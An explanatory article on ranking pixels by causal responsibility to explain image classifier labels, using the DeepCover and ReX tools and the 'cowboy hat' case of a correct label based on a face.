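# Ranking causes to explain image classifications, and finding correct labels reached for the wrong reason

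## When is a correct label still a mistake?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "mushroom" or "fire engine". It uses a picture's pixels to score every class, and its answer, the top-1 label, is the class with the highest score. Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose coefficients a training procedure adjusts on labelled examples. No one writes the network a rule for what a fire engine looks like, and such a rule can't simply be read off the finished network, so researchers have built tools that test it from outside. These tools cover part of the picture, check whether the label changes, and after many such trials rank the pixels by how far they caused the label. Occasionally, a ranking shows that a correct label was based on the wrong part of the picture.

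The problem got its name from a photograph of a person in a cowboy hat. In *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2020) gave the photograph to Xception, a network from Google, which correctly labelled it "cowboy hat". They then ran their own tool, DeepCover, which ranks pixels by comparing the network's labels for many partly covered copies of a picture. DeepCover collected pixels from the top of the ranking until they were enough to produce the label "cowboy hat" with everything else hidden, and those pixels showed the person's face.

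The researchers wrote that Xception had not, "technically speaking", misclassified the picture, but that "the explanation points to a flaw in the DNN's reasoning" (a DNN is a deep neural network). A year later Hana Chockler, a computer scientist at King's College London and one of the four, did call it a misclassification, in her 2021 slides *Causes and Explanations in Practical Applications*. She put the picture under the heading "Subtle misclassification", wrote "seems ok" beside the label, and credited the explanation with uncovering the misclassification. She showed the slide again in January 2022, in *Actual causality, responsibility, explanations, and fairness*. Another version from that year, in Chockler (2022), adds a remedy, "retrain".

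A misclassification ordinarily means a top-1 label that differs from the true one, and by that definition the paper is right and the slides are wrong. A subtle misclassification must instead be a label that looks correct but rests on evidence that should not support it. This definition depends heavily on a judgment about which evidence should support a label.

### What accuracy counts

The usual measure of a classifier is its accuracy on a test set, a collection of pictures that people have labelled and that were not used in training. If N(x) is the network's top-1 label for picture x, and y is the label people gave it, accuracy is the share of test pictures for which N(x) = y. The human label does not include a location, so which part of the picture the network relied on does not affect accuracy.

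Suppose one classifier recognizes cowboy hats by the brim and crown, and another by a sunlit face with a band of shadow across the forehead. If every cowboy hat in the test set sits on such a face, and no other test picture contains such a face, both classifiers score perfectly. If the hat hangs on a peg instead, only the first still labels it correctly. The shaded face is a spurious feature, meaning one that occurs with the class in the data but isn't part of what the class means. A test set can reveal that a classifier relies on a spurious feature only if some pictures show the feature without the class, or the class without the feature. Test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures, so they may not include such cases. Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019) made the general point in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks Using Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* that accuracy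 on held-out data is only as comprehensive as the data.

Faces and hats often appear together in ImageNet, the 1,000-class benchmark that supplied the pictures for these experiments. For *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) marked the faces in all 1,431,093 of its images, using detection software and then paid annotators to correct the results. Only three of the classes are about people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), yet 17% of the images contain at least one face. The figure is 58.9% for the clothing classes and 1.7% for birds. Many of the ImageNet photographs used to train or test a network on clothing therefore also show faces.

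The same counts limit how crude Xception's mistake can be. Faces also appear beside harmonicas, volleyballs and beer bottles, so a network that labelled every picture with a face "cowboy hat" would get thousands of pictures wrong, and its accuracy would be noticeably lower. If Xception does rely on faces for this class, it must do so in a narrower way, perhaps using only faces in a particular pose or light, or using faces only when nothing else in view suggests another label. High accuracy rules out only the kinds of reliance that cause errors on the test set.

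The experiment for which Yang and colleagues did their counting shows how little the score can depend on faces. They trained 15 networks on the original images, then trained them again with every face blurred in both the training and test images. Average top-1 accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.4%. A network can therefore do nearly as well on ImageNet without clear faces, which is mildly reassuring about the benchmark as a whole. But this is weak evidence about Xception, because a network trained on clear faces may still rely on them even if it could have learned to do without. Some classes also lost much more than the average. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the five highest-scoring, fell by almost nine percentage points for "mask" and "harmonica". Those objects sit on or against the face, however, so the blur covers them too, and even these losses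 do not show that the networks had been using the face itself.

### Label and evidence as separate questions

A label can be right or wrong, and the evidence behind it can be reasonable or unreasonable, which gives four cases. In *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) called these cases a "Reasonability Matrix" and counted the pictures in each. Their network labelled photographs of people as showing a man or a woman. For each of 750 test pictures they produced a heat map, a coloured overlay in which hotter areas mark the parts that mattered more to the label according to some measure. Three annotators then judged whether the highlighted area held enough detail to tell the person's gender, and whether it included anything unrelated to gender. The evidence counted as reasonable only if the answer was yes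 to the first question and no to the second, with disagreements settled by majority vote.

They compared several versions of the network, including one trained only on labels and another also trained on 295 maps on which an annotator had marked where the evidence should be.

| | Reasonable evidence | Unreasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct label**, labels alone | 306 | 310 |
| **Correct label**, labels and drawn maps | 518 | 104 |
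| **Wrong label**, labels alone | 33 | 101 |
| **Wrong label**, labels and drawn maps | 94 | 34 |

Half of the first network's correct labels had evidence that the annotators judged unreasonable, such as a bicycle beside the rider. The second network had two thirds fewer such labels, but its accuracy of 82.9% was not significantly different from the first network's 82.1%. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed this improvement. Wrong labels with reasonable evidence rose from 33 to 94, so reasonable evidence does not guarantee a correct label.

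The size of the improvement is uncertain because training with the drawn maps penalised the network for any distance between its heat map and the annotator's drawing, and the final judgement was also about heat maps. Some of the gain may therefore come from better-looking maps, with less change in what the network relies on. The basic observation does not depend on this study alone, though. Nguyen, Oberföll and Färber (2020), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, also start from correct labels that rest on incidental evidence. They measure how well an explanation lines up with the object in the picture, and report that further training can improve the focus on the object without loss of accuracy. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) applies the same four-way split to models that handle pictures and text together and write out a reason for their answer. It sorts answers by whether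 the prediction is correct and, separately, by whether the written rationale fits both the image and the decision.

The cowboy hat belongs with the 310. The paper that reported it also shows two ordinary errors, pictures that Xception wrongly labelled "wool" and "whistle". The pixels DeepCover picks out help explain these errors, because the features behind the wrong label resemble those that would support the right one. But an engineer can find such errors without an explanation tool, because any label that differs from the human one lowers the accuracy score and puts the picture on a list of failures to review. The cowboy hat is not on that list because it counts as a success. Chockler's slides make a similar contrast by placing the hat right after a well-known experiment in which a classifier called a husky a wolf.

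Whether a correct label based on the wrong evidence is a mistake is debatable. People also use context, and someone who guesses that a dark blur above a rider's face is a hat will usually be right. If a classifier is only used on photographs like those in its test set, relying on faces does no harm. But *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021) warns that statistical signals hidden in benchmark datasets can produce models that fail on new data from a different distribution. It therefore seems best to treat a subtle misclassification as a prediction that the classifier will make ordinary errors on other photographs, such as failing to label a hat on a peg or applying the hat label to a photograph of a bareheaded man. The claim that Xception makes subtle misclassifications can then be tested, and it could turn out to be false.

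Human surprise is a poor substitute for that check. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, write that an explanation which makes no sense may indicate a fault, but also that a good explanation should reveal the information a model uses even when that information is not intuitive to a human. An odd explanation is therefore only a reason to investigate. In the abstract of a March 2026 talk, *Using actual causality for debugging and explainability*, Chockler treats explanation as a debugging technique, distinct from the traditional aim of producing something for people to understand. This view goes back to her doctoral work on formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, where a check can pass without having tested what its users cared about. She put the question to Chen (2024), in *Explaining AI with the help of philosophy*, as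 "How do we explain no errors found?"

### What one explanation can carry

A person can check a label by looking at the picture, but checking the evidence behind it requires a tool, and the result depends on how the tool works. DeepCover and its successor ReX, the tool that Chockler and colleagues describe, give explanations that are local, post hoc and black-box. A local explanation applies to one picture, not to other pictures with the same label. A post hoc explanation is produced after the fact, for a network that was not designed to be explainable. A black-box method has no access to the network's interior. It sends in pictures and reads the top-1 label, which may be the only output a proprietary system provides. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, computed their heat maps from quantities inside the network.

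These black-box tools change the input by masking it. They replace some pixels with a fixed baseline value, such as a plain background colour, so that the network can no longer use what was there. Each masked copy of the picture is called a mutant. The tool uses the labels of many mutants to rank the pixels, and it can display the ranking as a heat map. A heat map has no clear cutoff, so the viewer has to decide which pixels rank high enough to matter. DeepCover and ReX therefore also extract a sufficient explanation, which is a minimal set of pixels that yields the original top-1 label when everything else is masked. In practice the set may contain a few pixels too many, because finding a truly minimal one takes too long. Even so, in one of Chockler and colleagues' examples, less than 1% of a photograph is enough for the label "ladybug".

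In the cowboy hat example, the face alone, with the rest of the picture masked, was enough for Xception to label the image "cowboy hat". This is strange, but the 2020 paper goes further than this result when it concludes that the decision was based on the face and not on the hat.

The hat may have been sufficient too. Sun and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that a picture can have many sufficient explanations, and DeepCover returns only one. If the hat alone would also have produced the label, Xception had two ways to reach the right answer, and DeepCover happened to report the odd one. That would be a much milder fault than not using the hat at all.

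Even if the face is sufficient for the label, it may not be necessary. To test this, we can mask only the face, leaving the hat and everything else visible, and see whether the label changes. If it stays the same, the label for this image did not depend on the face.

ImageNet also has no class for "face", so a network shown only a face must still choose one of its 1,000 classes, and "cowboy hat" may be the best match available. A face on a blank background is an out-of-distribution image, unlike the photographs the network was trained on, so the network's answer may be a weak guide to how it classifies whole pictures.

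Finally, this is only one photograph among the 16 examples of DeepCover's output on Xception that Sun and colleagues printed, most of them unremarkable. In their 2019 paper, they had found the explanations for the same network highly consistent with intuition. The case could be an isolated result or part of a pattern. To tell which, someone would have to repeat the analysis on many pictures of cowboy hats, with and without faces, and on pictures of bareheaded people.

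## What makes a pixel a cause, and how are causes ranked?

Courts often decide what caused an event with the "but for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. By the same test, a region of a picture is a cause of the label if masking that region changes the label. The test fails when two regions are each enough to produce the label. Suppose this is true of the hat and the face in the cowboy hat photograph, which Xception labels. Masking only one of them leaves the label unchanged, so neither passes the test. The label then seems to have no cause in the picture, even though masking both would remove it.

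*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) retells a story that philosophers use to illustrate the problem. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and both aim perfectly. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway, so her throw fails the but-for test, yet we still want to call it the cause. In 2001 Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and Judea Pearl proposed that something can also be a cause if it makes a difference only after something else changes. If Billy does not throw, the bottle shatters only if Suzy throws. This imagined change is called a contingency, and anything that passes the but-for test under a permitted contingency is an actual cause. The word "actual" means that the claim is about one particular outcome, unlike a general claim such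 as "smoking causes lung cancer".

Most of the difficulty is in deciding which contingencies to permit. If Suzy doesn't throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on Billy, so a rule that permitted every contingency would make Billy's throw a cause too. Halpern and Pearl therefore added variables for whose rock hits the bottle, and restricted the contingencies. They revised the restrictions in 2005, and Halpern simplified them in 2015. In his 2015 version, other variables can only be held at the values they actually had. Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, so if we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, which makes Suzy's throw a cause. Halpern conceded that he knew of no convincing argument that any definition of causation is the right one, and aimed only to show that his is useful.

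### Degrees of responsibility

These definitions determine whether something is a cause, but ranking causes requires numbers. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters is a but-for cause with responsibility 1, because switching one vote reverses the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, a supporter's vote decides the result only after five others have switched sides, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6. In a 1001–0 win, each has responsibility 1/501. Anything that is not a cause has responsibility 0. The measure ignores intentions, so "responsibility" has no moral sense here.

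Responsibility depends on the causal model as well as on the event. Suzy's throw has responsibility 1/2 if the model contains only the two throws and the bottle. If the model also records hits, her throw has responsibility 1, because holding Billy's miss fixed changes nothing that happened. It drops back to 1/2 if we rule out the case where Billy throws and misses, on the grounds that he never misses. A pixel's responsibility also depends on the model of the picture and the classifier.

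### One switch per pixel

For ReX, Chockler and colleagues use a two-layer model. The first layer has one variable for each pixel, which is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked. The second layer is a single output, O, which is 1 when the network gives the partly masked picture its original top-1 label and 0 otherwise. O therefore shows only whether the label stays the same, not the network's confidence or which label replaced it. The rule for O covers everything that happens inside the network, which suits ReX because it has no access to the network's internals. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) uses the same model.

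The first definition of a cause for this setting came from Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, when the tool was still called CET. A pixel p is a cause of the label if there is a set P of pixels that meets three conditions:

- **SC1.** p is not in P.
- **SC2.** Masking any subset of P leaves the label unchanged.
- **SC3.** Masking P and p together changes the label.

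Such a set P is a witness that p is a cause. The responsibility of p is 1/(k+1), where k is the number of pixels in its smallest witness. If masking p alone changes the label, the empty set is a witness and the responsibility is 1. If p has no witness, its responsibility is 0.

An imaginary version of the cowboy hat case has four regions: the crown of the hat (A), its brim (B), the face (C) and the sky (D). The classifier keeps the label exactly when C is visible or A and B are both visible. No region passes the but-for test, because masking any one of them alone leaves the label unchanged. Once C is masked, though, masking either A or B removes the label, so {C} is a witness for both A and B. Either {A} or {B} is a witness for C. All three regions therefore have a smallest witness set of size one and a responsibility of 1/2. D has no witness, because masking it never changes the label, so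 its responsibility is 0.

Chockler, Kroening and Sun built on the 2005 version of actual causality because it allows single pixels to be causes. Under the set-based 2015 version, the causes in this example are the pairs {A, C} and {B, C}, the smallest groups whose masking removes the label, and each region is only part of a cause. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025), which uses the set-based version, states that each member of a cause in a two-layer model with independent inputs has responsibility 1 divided by the size of that cause, so A, B and C each still have responsibility 1/2.

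### Starting from a blank picture

A witness set is found by starting with the whole picture and taking pixels away. A sufficient explanation comes from the opposite direction, starting with everything masked and restoring pixels until the label returns. Chockler and colleagues define it with two conditions on a set E of pixels:

- **EXIM1.** If E is visible and every other pixel is masked, then O = 1.
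- **EXIM2.** No strict subset of E satisfies EXIM1.

In their notation, EXIM1 is (M, u₀) ⊨ [E = 1](O = 1), where M is the causal model, u₀ is the context in which every pixel is masked, and [E = 1] means unmasking E. The four-region picture has two sufficient explanations, {C} and {A, B}. Both are minimal because neither contains a smaller set that works, even though one is larger than the other. If the network gives the blank picture the original label, the only explanation is the empty set. The same paper proves that in all other cases, the sufficient explanations are exactly the actual causes, by Halpern's 2015 definition, of the blank picture not getting that label.

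This kind of sufficiency is narrow because EXIM1 tests E against only one masked background. Showing more of the picture could add evidence for another class and change the label. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, add that the network's confidence in the label may be very low when it sees only a sufficient set. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use a stricter definition, in which an explanation must hold across a chosen set of contexts, such as the original picture and all partly covered versions of it. They also consider explanations that hold only with some probability. For a cat's head, this probability is the share of images that the network would label "cat" if the head were pasted onto them. They point out that if the head is small, the network might give that label only to the original picture.

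The 2026 paper derives a second measure from its definition. The sufficient responsibility of a pixel is 1/|E|, where E is the smallest sufficient explanation that contains the pixel and |E| is the number of pixels in it. A pixel that belongs to no sufficient explanation gets 0. Applied to the four regions, the two measures give different rankings:

| Region | Smallest witness set | Witness-based responsibility | Smallest sufficient explanation | Sufficient responsibility |
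|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {C} | 1/2 | {A, B} | 1/2 |
| B | {C} | 1/2 | {A, B} | 1/2 |
| C | {A} or {B} | 1/2 | {C} | 1 |
| D | none | 0 | none | 0 |

### Two rankings under one name

A pixel's witness-based responsibility falls when other evidence could replace it, while its sufficient responsibility falls when it needs many other pixels to produce the label. If masking a vote means giving it to the opponent, the smallest winning set is six votes in both the 11–0 and the 6–5 election. Every supporter then has a sufficient responsibility of 1/6 in both, so sufficient responsibility doesn't reflect the difference between the elections that Chockler and Halpern invented their measure to capture.

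There is still a good argument for the newer measure. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, imagine a rule that approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. One applicant meets every condition. They argue that her credit score is more relevant than her age, because the score would have been enough by itself. Witness-based responsibility does not reflect this difference. It gives all four facts about her 1/3, because reversing the decision takes at least three changes. Their proposed "Responsibility index" gives the credit score and the bank balance 1, and age and purpose 1/2. This index predates sufficient responsibility by three years and has the same form, except that its explanations must guarantee the outcome whatever values the other features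 take. They also describe an index that counts the explanations containing a feature, which would give A, B and C equal scores again.

Sufficient responsibility also depends on how many pixels the evidence covers. Suppose C covers 300 pixels, A and B cover 50 each, and a region counts as evidence only if all its pixels are visible. Each pixel in C then has a sufficient responsibility of 1/300, and each pixel in A or B has 1/100, so the order in the table reverses. Witness-based responsibility stays at 1/2 for all 400 pixels, because hiding one pixel of C makes the label depend on every pixel of A and B, and vice versa.

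In the imaginary cowboy hat example, sufficient responsibility ranks the face above the crown and the brim, although the whole hat would also have produced the label. So when an explanation looks suspicious because a face tops such a ranking, that may only mean the face is more compact evidence than the hat. The real cowboy hat result came from DeepCover's fault-localization scores, which are neither of these measures, but any explanation built from the top of a ranking depends on what that ranking favours.

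Authors do not always make clear which measure they mean. Chockler, Kroening and Sun use the witness-based measure, and Chockler and colleagues define the sufficient one in 2026. Kelly and colleagues write only that ReX ranks pixels by an approximate degree of responsibility. The 2026 paper is also inconsistent. Its printed algorithm still returns 1/(k+1), where k is the number of masked regions, as in 2021. But in its discussion of a label that needs two regions together, each region has responsibility 0.5, which fits the sufficient measure. Under the witness-based measure, each would have responsibility 1, because masking either region alone removes the label.

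### A link to fault diagnosis

Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, connects the witness-based measure with consistency-based diagnosis, a method that Ray Reiter proposed in 1987 for finding broken parts in a machine. The method starts with a description of how the parts should behave and an observation that contradicts it. A diagnosis is a set of parts such that assuming they are faulty removes the contradiction. In Bertossi's example, an AND gate feeds an OR gate whose other input is 1, so the circuit should output 1, but it outputs 0. The contradiction remains if we assume that only the AND gate is faulty, but disappears if we assume that the OR gate is, so the OR gate alone is a minimal diagnosis.

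Bertossi shows that a part is an actual cause of the contradiction exactly when it belongs to some minimal diagnosis, and that the other parts in that diagnosis are its contingency. Its responsibility is therefore 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal diagnosis that includes it. To explain a classifier, he treats the label as the fault and looks for input values that would have to be "abnormal" for the label to change. In the four-region picture, the minimal diagnoses are {A, C} and {B, C}, so A, B and C again each have a responsibility of 1/2.

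Diagnosis theory also supplies a way to find these sets. An engineer first collects the conflicts, which are groups of parts that cannot all be working, and then chooses at least one part from each. In the four-region picture, the conflicts are the two sufficient explanations, {C} and {A, B}, because the label stays as long as either is fully visible. So if showing more of a picture never removes the label, a full list of sufficient explanations also determines the witness-based ranking. In 2017, Bertossi and Salimi used this link to design algorithms for explaining the answers to database queries. For classifiers, Bertossi has so far worked through small logical examples, without experiments, and it's unclear whether the idea would help with real photographs.

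### Why the tools have to approximate

Applying the definitions directly means testing every subset of pixels, which is feasible only for tiny images. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels and 2^50,176 possible masks, a number with more than 15,000 digits.

Even checking a single proposed explanation is hard, because confirming it means ruling out every smaller subset that might also yield the label. One such subset is enough to refute it, and problems with short refutations like this form the class co-NP. Chockler and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set is a sufficient explanation is co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in that class. Chockler, Kroening and Sun had earlier described exact explanation as DP-complete, where DP is a class that combines an NP condition with a co-NP one. The problem is somewhat easier than that because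 the pixel variables do not influence one another, but it remains intractable.

A black-box tool cannot rule out a subset it hasn't tested, because the network might return the label for that subset. Showing a network more pixels may also remove the label. If it never did, masking the explanation's pixels one at a time would be enough. ReX's explanations average 3% to 5% of a picture, or about 1,500 to 2,500 pixels at this size, so that would take a few thousand tests at most.

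Ranking causes is no easier. A binary search could find the size of the smallest explanation in a 50,176-pixel image by asking about 16 times whether an explanation of a given size or smaller exists, but each of these questions is intractable. The formal result, which means roughly this, is that computing sufficient responsibility is complete for the class FP^NP[log n]. Chockler and Halpern give the same class for the original measure in models where every variable has two values, and a harder class for models in general.

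These results concern the worst case, and typical photographs may be easier. Chockler and Halpern expected in 2024 that complexity would not be an obstacle in practice, because approximations come very close to the exact explanation for all but "very convoluted inputs". That is plausible but hard to check on full-size photographs, because there is usually no exact answer to compare with. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) gives an idea of how many inputs exact methods can handle. Its program finds every minimal actual cause of a network's output, using the network's internal weights to rule out many combinations at once. With a limit of three minutes per case, it finished all its tests with up to 28 two-valued inputs, while brute force began to run out of time at 22. For pictures, ReX instead ranks large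 blocks of pixels, called superpixels, and then subdivides the promising ones.

### Are pixels independent?

All of this assumes that the pixel variables are causally independent, so that changing one does not change the others. Chockler and Halpern called this assumption non-trivial and in general untrue, since a group of pixels that shows a cat's ear should have a group below it that shows an eye. They adopted it anyway because it makes explanations much easier to extract.

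Chockler and Halpern also turned the Suzy and Billy example into an image. Two pixels have power, but the first switches the second off when it lights up. The classifier labels the image "active" if either pixel is lit. Switching off the first pixel would let the second light up, so the label would stay the same and the but-for test would fail, as it does for Suzy. Existing tools would still name the first pixel as the explanation, but only because they ignore the connection between the pixels. Chockler and Halpern concluded that good explanations will need to account for such connections and that no current approach does.

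Two years later Chockler and colleagues defended independence as an accurate description of images, not just a convenience. They argue that a network classifies data, not the scene the data represents. The scene explains why ears and eyes occur together, but covering the ear in an image file doesn't change the pixels of the eye. They point to their own collection of "photobombed" pictures, which are ImageNet photographs with patches of colour laid over them. Each is still a valid image, and its uncovered pixels are unchanged. They allow that the assumption may fail for networks designed to learn causes and not just correlations, such as concept bottleneck models. Chockler is an author of both papers, and the 2026 one cites the 2024 one for a fuller discussion.

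Much of the disagreement comes from a change in what the variables represent. In 2024 each variable stood for a pixel's colour and intensity, which depend on the scene, whereas in 2026 each stands for a mask, and anyone with the image file can switch one mask without changing another. The 2026 position seems right for determining which pixels a network used. Switching masks independently also makes it possible to test a face without its hat, however often the two appear together in the data.

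But the mask model can't trace evidence in an image back to its source in the scene. For the imaginary network that recognizes cowboy hats by a shaded forehead, the hat is a cause of the label in the scene, because taking it off the person would also remove the shadow. Masking the hat in the image file leaves the shadow in place, so a ranking would identify only the forehead as a cause. Deciding whether the network is making a mistake therefore requires considering how hats cast shadows in sunlight, as well as the pixels.

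With other kinds of data, ignoring such dependencies can change the result considerably. Strobel and colleagues trained a network to flag households in the US food assistance programme for a review of possible errors in their benefits. They then used the programme's regulations to model how the inputs depend on one another. When they treated the inputs as independent instead, the median number of causes per flagged household rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes were false under that model. These figures do not apply to masked pixels, because the inputs describe a household's circumstances, where changing one fact can change another. A comparable test for photographs would need a causal model of the scene, including which objects cast shadows on which.

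## How do the tools compute the ranking and the explanation?

DeepCover and ReX extract a sufficient explanation from a ranking in the same way, but they compute the ranking differently. DeepCover masks pixels at random and looks for statistical patterns in the resulting labels, whereas ReX divides the image into blocks and keeps subdividing the ones that matter.

The tools' names can be confusing. Sun and colleagues called their tool PROTOZOA in 2019 and DeepCover in 2020. The responsibility-based method first appeared in a 2021 paper as CET. In a revised version of that paper, *Explanations for Occluded Images*, Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) built the method into DeepCover as "dc-causal" and called the older ranking "dc-sbfl", so a figure credited to "DeepCover" may come from either ranking. ReX's *Background information* page now lists the 2020 DeepCover paper as the first paper on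 ReX.

### Treating pixels like lines of code

DeepCover borrows its ranking method from software debugging. When a program passes some tests and fails others, an engineer can record which lines ran in each test and look for lines that ran mostly in the failing ones. Smytzek and Zeller (2022) present this as the basic idea of statistical fault localization, which their toolkit, *SFLKit*, applies to Python programs. *How Execution Features Relate to Failures* (2025) illustrates it with a short function that should return the middle of three numbers. Running the function's sixth line correlates with failure more strongly than running any other line, so an engineer would look there first.

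A formula turns the counts into a "suspiciousness" score for each line. One of the most widely used is Ochiai:

score = a_ef / √((a_ef + a_nf) × (a_ef + a_ep))

Here a_ef is the number of failing tests that ran the line, a_nf the number of failing tests that didn't, and a_ep the number of passing tests that ran it. The formula comes from Ochiai's 1957 study of where soles and related fishes live around Japan. Suppose a program fails four tests out of ten. A line that ran in all four failing tests and one passing test scores 4/√(4 × 5), or 0.89. A line that ran in all ten tests scores only 4/√(4 × 10), or 0.63, although it also ran in every failing test.

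A high score doesn't prove that the line is faulty. A harmless line may run in every failing test just because it comes right before the faulty one. *How Execution Features Relate to Failures* adds that a developer who knows the right location may still not know why the failure occurred.

Sun and colleagues treat each pixel as a line of code and each mutant as a test. A visible pixel corresponds to a line that ran, and the network's label determines the test result. To build the test suite, DeepCover picks a starting share of pixels to mask and chooses that many at random. It masks slightly more pixels next time if the mutant keeps the original label, and slightly fewer if the label changes. The share settles around where the label is about as likely to stay the same as to change, so the suite has similar numbers of both outcomes to compare. The standard suite has 2,000 mutants per picture.

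In the imaginary cowboy hat picture, either the face or the whole hat is enough for the label. The picture has only four regions, so all 16 possible mutants can be tested, including the untouched picture and the blank one. Ten of them keep the label.

| Region | Visible, label kept | Visible, label lost | Masked, label kept | Masked, label lost | Ochiai | Wong-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (face) | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.89 | 8 |
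| A (crown) | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 4 |
| B (brim) | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 4 |
| D (sky) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.56 | 2 |

For the face, the Ochiai score is 8/√(10 × 8), or 0.89. The simpler Wong-II formula, a_ef − a_ep, subtracts the second column from the first. Both formulas rank the face first, then the two parts of the hat, then the sky. The sky has no effect on the label and has a responsibility of 0, but its Ochiai score is 0.56 because more than half of all mutants keep the label whatever happens to the sky. DeepCover's scores are therefore meaningful only as a ranking.

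These scores treat a mutant that *keeps* the label as a failing test, because DeepCover looks for the pixels behind a label just as a debugger looks for the lines behind a failure. Sun and colleagues print the opposite convention, in which a changed label counts as a failure. Taken literally, their definitions give Ochiai scores of 0 for the face, 0.29 for the crown and brim, and 0.43 for the sky. This reverses the order, so DeepCover would build its explanations from the least relevant pixels. Their published explanations mostly show the object, so the printed definition is probably a mistake and the tool presumably ranks pixels in the opposite order. The convention in the table is therefore the better one for reimplementing DeepCover from the paper.

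DeepCover supports four formulas (the other two are Zoltar and Tarantula), out of more than a hundred in the debugging literature. Surveys have found no single best formula for software, but the choice should matter less for pictures. When every region is visible in exactly half of the mutants, as in the table, the first column determines the other three, so all four formulas must rank the regions in the same order. DeepCover's random masks come close to this because they leave every pixel visible about equally often.

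Random masking also gives DeepCover an advantage over ordinary debugging. The lines of a program run in fixed sequences, so a harmless line can look suspicious because it runs alongside a faulty one. In a random mutant, a pixel of sky is no more likely than any other pixel to be visible alongside the hat. So if a pixel is clearly more strongly associated with the label than other pixels are, that pixel has a real effect on the label, averaged over many random mutants.

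The drawback is that with 2,000 mutants and 50,176 pixels, some irrelevant pixels will score well by luck. When Sun and colleagues cut the number of mutants from 2,000 to 200, the average explanation grew by 3% of the picture. They take this as a sign that DeepCover is not very sensitive to the number of mutants. But in their tests on the network VGG16, nearly 40% of explanations covered a tenth of the picture or less, and adding 3% of the picture to an explanation that small enlarges it substantially.

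### Splitting the picture into blocks

ReX first cuts the picture at a random position into four rectangular blocks of pixels, called superpixels, and tests which combinations of them are enough to produce the label. Four superpixels give 15 combinations with at least one visible. One of these is the whole picture, whose label is already known, so ReX needs to test only 14. The number of combinations roughly doubles with every extra superpixel, so ten would give 1,023. Chockler and colleagues argue that starting with more superpixels would gain nothing, because later splits recover the same detail.

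ReX then gives each superpixel a responsibility. It looks for mutants in which the superpixel is visible and the network still gives the original label, but would change it if that superpixel were masked too. If k is the smallest number of masked superpixels in any such mutant, the responsibility is 1/(k+1). If the four superpixels happened to match the regions of the cowboy hat picture, then the crown, brim and face would each get 1/2 and the sky would get 0, as before.

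The third condition appears in the text of the 2026 paper but is missing from its printed Algorithm 1, and both 2021 versions have the same omission. The condition is essential because, without it, the untouched picture would meet the conditions for every superpixel with k = 0, and all of them, including the sky, would get a responsibility of 1. Even with the condition, the rule is slightly looser than the definition of a witness in the previous section, because it doesn't check that masking only some of the k superpixels would also keep the label. This matters only if masking more of a picture can bring back a label that masking less has removed.

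It's unclear whether the released program computes this witness-based measure or sufficient responsibility. The documentation for ReX's *resp_maps* describes a function that updates the responsibility maps with all "passing" mutants, those that keep the label. That fits the sufficient measure somewhat better, though the documentation gives no formula.

Next, ReX splits each promising superpixel into four again and repeats the tests. If one superpixel is enough for the label, ReX can subdivide it with everything else masked. If the label needs two superpixels, such as the upper and lower left of the picture, masking either one would lose the label, so ReX keeps one fully visible while it subdivides the other, and then swaps them. The superpixel that stays whole gains no extra responsibility while the other is subdivided. *3D ReX* (2025) applies the same procedure to brain scans, with small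 cubes of volume in place of pixels.

The printed algorithm follows every combination with a responsibility above 0, but the number of these can grow quickly, so in their experiments Chockler and colleagues kept only one item in the queue, the passing mutant with the smallest visible area. This shortcut has a large effect on what ReX finds. In the cowboy hat picture, the face alone and the whole hat would both pass the first round. If the face covers the smaller area, ReX continues with the face and drops the hat, despite their equal responsibility. The hat can then enter the ranking only from another random start, such as one where the first cut goes through the face. Users can choose other ways to prune the queue, and the pruning function in ReX's code documentation has a different default, "intersection". The setting is therefore worth reporting with any result.

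ReX stops subdividing when a superpixel contains fewer than 10 pixels, when all four superpixels have the same responsibility, or when it has used up a budget set by the user. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, seven even splits are enough to get below 10 pixels. The equal-responsibility rule saves time, but it also stops ReX when the object is in the centre of the picture and the network needs a part of it from every quarter. All four superpixels then have the same responsibility, so the split doesn't rank them, and ReX has to start again with a different split.

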